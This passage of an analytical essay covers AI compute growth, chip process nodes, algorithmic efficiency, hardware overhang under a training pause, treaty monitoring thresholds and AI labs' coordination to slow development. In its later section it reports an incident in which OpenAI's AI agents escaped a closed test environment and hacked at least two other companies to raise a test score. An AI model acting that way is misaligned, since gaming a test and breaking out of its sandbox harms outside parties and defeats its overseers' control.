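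Spending matters even more for the largest projects. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, found that each year the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold, while their hardware cost and power use doubled.

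### How much comes from smaller transistors?

Performance per dollar depends on transistor size, chip design, packaging and the seller's profit margin. Epoch AI does not separate these factors, but its figures for individual chips allow a rough check. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on its 7-nanometre process, and both the H100 and the newer GB300 on versions of its 5-nanometre process.

| Chip and date of sale | TSMC process | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
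|---|---|---|
| A100, early 2023 | 7 nm | 0.63 |
| H100, early 2023 | 5 nm | 0.80 |
| H100, late 2025 | 5 nm | 1.00 |
| GB300, late 2025 | 5 nm | 2.33 |

Performance per dollar improved by 27 percent from the A100 to the H100, which used a new node, and by 133 percent from the H100 to the GB300, which stayed within the same family of processes. Prices distort the comparison, since Nvidia could charge a lot for the H100 when AI companies were short of chips. But the GB300 shows that buyers can get much more for their money without a new node. Part of the gain came from packaging, which joins two large pieces of silicon in each GB300 processor.

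*The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin's analysis of how the end of Moore's law would affect AI, gives an older example. Google's third-generation AI chips did two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100, although Google's chips used 16-nanometre technology and Nvidia's used 12-nanometre.

Smaller transistors will add little at the next node, A14, which raises density only about 1.2-fold. If nodes arrive every two and a half years and processing costs do not rise, transistors per dollar will grow 7.6 percent a year. Measured in doublings per year, this is less than a fifth of the recent rate of improvement in performance per dollar.

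### The delay from a slower cycle

Suppose first that all chip improvement slowed to half its present rate, so that performance per dollar doubled every 3.5 years instead of every 1.7. It would then grow by a factor of √1.49, or 1.22, each year. If spending kept growing by 68 percent, total computing power would grow by

**1.68 × 1.22 ≈ 2.05**

times a year instead of 2.5. A hundredfold increase would take 6.4 years instead of 5.0.

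A slower node cycle would have a smaller effect, because designers could keep improving chips. If each cycle took 50 percent longer, the contribution from smaller transistors would fall from 7.6 to 5.0 percent a year, and total growth would fall from 2.5-fold to 2.44-fold a year. The hundredfold increase would then come about seven weeks later.

Both results assume that spending keeps growing quickly, but it may not. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can borrow to cover the difference, but not without limit. The table also shows what would happen if spending grew only 10 percent a year.

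| Time for a hundredfold increase | Chips improve as now | Node cycle lengthens by half | All chip improvement halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 68% a year | 5.0 years | 5.2 years | 6.4 years |
| Spending grows 10% a year | 9.3 years | 9.8 years | 15.6 years |

Chip improvement matters much more in the second row because it accounts for most of the remaining growth. A longer node cycle then delays AI progress by about six months instead of seven weeks.

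The calculation also ignores how companies might change their spending in response to the slowdown. A company that needed a certain amount of computing power might spend more to get it. Its chips would take longer to become obsolete, so it could spread their cost over more years. Another company might decide that AI projects were no longer worth the price and spend less.

Electricity could limit AI before money does. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses. For a company that cannot get more power, computing per watt matters more than computing per dollar, and new nodes improve computing per watt more. The power savings TSMC expects from A14 would allow 33 to 43 percent more computing from the same supply, or 12 to 15 percent more a year over two and a half years. That is roughly twice the annual gain from density.

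A slower cycle would also take years to affect AI companies, because some designers of AI chips adopt new nodes late (Nvidia took about four years to move to 3 nanometres). If TSMC postponed A14 beyond 2028, the delay would probably affect no AI data centres before 2029, and some only from 2032.

### Algorithms need no new node

A better algorithm lets a developer get the same result with fewer operations, on chips it already owns. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year, which would be much faster than chips improve.

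Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, drew on the company's own records for *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. Kaplan says that outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so the estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year may also be too high.

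The pattern is similar for prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Dividing by 1.49 to remove the effect of better chips leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. Competition between AI companies probably explains some of this remaining decline, and better algorithms probably explain much of the rest.

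*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a lower figure in a controlled experiment. Small language models were trained with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and fairly easy tests. It also covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore missed any gains that appear only at large scale or in later stages.

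The growth in effective computing power is the growth in computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The next table shows how much slower chip improvement would delay a hundredfold increase in effective computing power if spending keeps growing at its current rate.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Delay if the node cycle lengthens by half | Delay if all chip improvement halves |
|---|---|---|
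| Sixfold | 6 days | 7 weeks |
| 1.9-fold | 17 days | 5 months |

### The case that chips still matter

Constantin wrote *The Transistor Cliff* when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, and argued that hardware would soon hold AI back. The number of operations available for training a model is

**training time × number of processor cores × peak speed × share of time in use**

Training already took months, so Constantin expected further growth in training compute to come mainly from more and faster processors. Shrinking transistors had been one of the main ways to make processors faster, and she expected transistors to reach physical limits around 2030. After that, companies would have to buy far more chips, at far greater cost.

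Memory looked like an even tighter limit. Over twenty years, processors had become 90,000 times as fast, but ordinary memory could supply them with data only 30 times as fast. Constantin calculated that if developers let the time spent moving data no more than double, the computing power used in a training run could grow only threefold by 2030. In that case, a model worthy of the name GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040.

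OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Developers got around the memory limit in ways Constantin had listed as possible. They bought high-bandwidth memory, at about $120 a gigabyte compared with $3 for ordinary memory, and adopted algorithms that fetch data less often. They also spent much more than before. Her argument still applies if spending stops growing, because most further growth would then have to come from better chips.

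Newer work gives another reason to think that chips matter: researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

**pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45**

Here "labour" includes work done by AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share below half.

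We estimate from the model that if the rate of all chip improvement halved for five years, researchers would then have 37 percent as much computing power as they would otherwise, and software progress would be 36 percent slower. If only the node cycle lengthened by half, software progress would be about 5 percent slower. The table of delays above leaves out this effect, so its figures are too low, especially for slowdowns that last many years.

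Counting operations can also understate how useful a new chip is. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on fast memory and on connections between chips, and newer chips improve both. These are mostly improvements in design and packaging, which a longer node cycle would not stop.

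### Pausing AI while chips improve

Some people worry that if AI development paused while chips kept improving, progress would jump when the pause ended. They call the unused computing power a hardware overhang.

If governments banned larger training runs for five years and chips kept improving at today's rate, a developer could buy 7.3 times as much computing power for the same money when the ban ended. The factor would be 2.7 if the rate of improvement halved, and 6.5 if the node cycle lengthened by half and nothing else changed. The developer could also take over chips that other companies had bought during the ban to run existing models.

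Algorithms could produce a much larger jump. If they improved sixfold a year for five years, the total gain would be nearly 7,800-fold. Including algorithmic research in a pause would therefore matter far more than including new nodes.

The danger of a jump after a pause is that several years of progress would come at once, with few intermediate systems to learn from when things go wrong. Even so, the outcome would not necessarily be worse than with no pause, because developers would then have used the better chips as they arrived and reached the same level sooner. A pause would also reduce demand for AI chips, giving companies less reason to develop and build them, and it would give safety researchers five more years to work.

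Better chips also make a pause harder to enforce. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, monitoring would begin above about $500,000 worth of AI chips at 2025 prices. At the current rate of improvement, the same computing power would cost about $68,000 in 2030. If chips improved half as fast, it would cost about $184,000, so fewer people could afford to train models in secret.

Algorithmic progress creates the same problem faster. The treaty limits training to 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure Kaplan mentioned. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. After Kaplan's post, backslashN (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored computers might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, or might be already. Another user pointed out that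 Kaplan had written about most, not all, of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more operations.

### Is AI a trend that no laboratory controls?

AI developers now describe their position much as chip makers once described theirs. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They asked the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development, writing that no company could do so alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

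The letter came after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

In November, Anthropic went further by delaying a model without such an incident. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend) and protect it better against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

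The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects the six-week delay to have much less effect on the field, because Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continue during that time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low.

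In the same model, a rule that applies to every new AI system has a larger effect. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger AI system to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. If it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Similarly, lengthening the time between all chip nodes would have a larger effect than delaying a single node.

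AI developers have also begun to discuss something like the chip industry's roadmap, though it would make companies wait rather than give them dates to beat. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

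Kaplan doubts that a limit on loss alone would work, because developers can improve a model after pretraining by rewarding it for good results. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Such a limit could push companies to rely more on this later training, which has its own risks. Chip makers could similarly get around a limit on transistor density by using larger packages.

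AI differs most from chips in how quickly a rival can catch up. SMIC is more than five years behind TSMC. In AI, models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. American AI companies could therefore hold back for perhaps a year before China caught up. For this reason, Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to make the risks very small would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China but considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

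An agreement should be easier to keep when leads are short. In the repeated game described earlier, a firm gains from cheating only if it can stay ahead for years before its rival responds, and an AI company that broke an agreement might lose its lead within months. But outsiders would first have to notice the breach. When Anthropic announced its delay, a reader on LessWrong asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway.

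The repeated game also assumes that a rival can eventually catch up. A better chip does little to speed up construction of the next factory, but a better AI model can help design its successor. If that help became large enough, a company that broke an agreement might extend its lead instead of losing it. It would then earn 8 in every period instead of falling back to 4, so no threat of future competition would persuade it to keep the agreement and earn 6.
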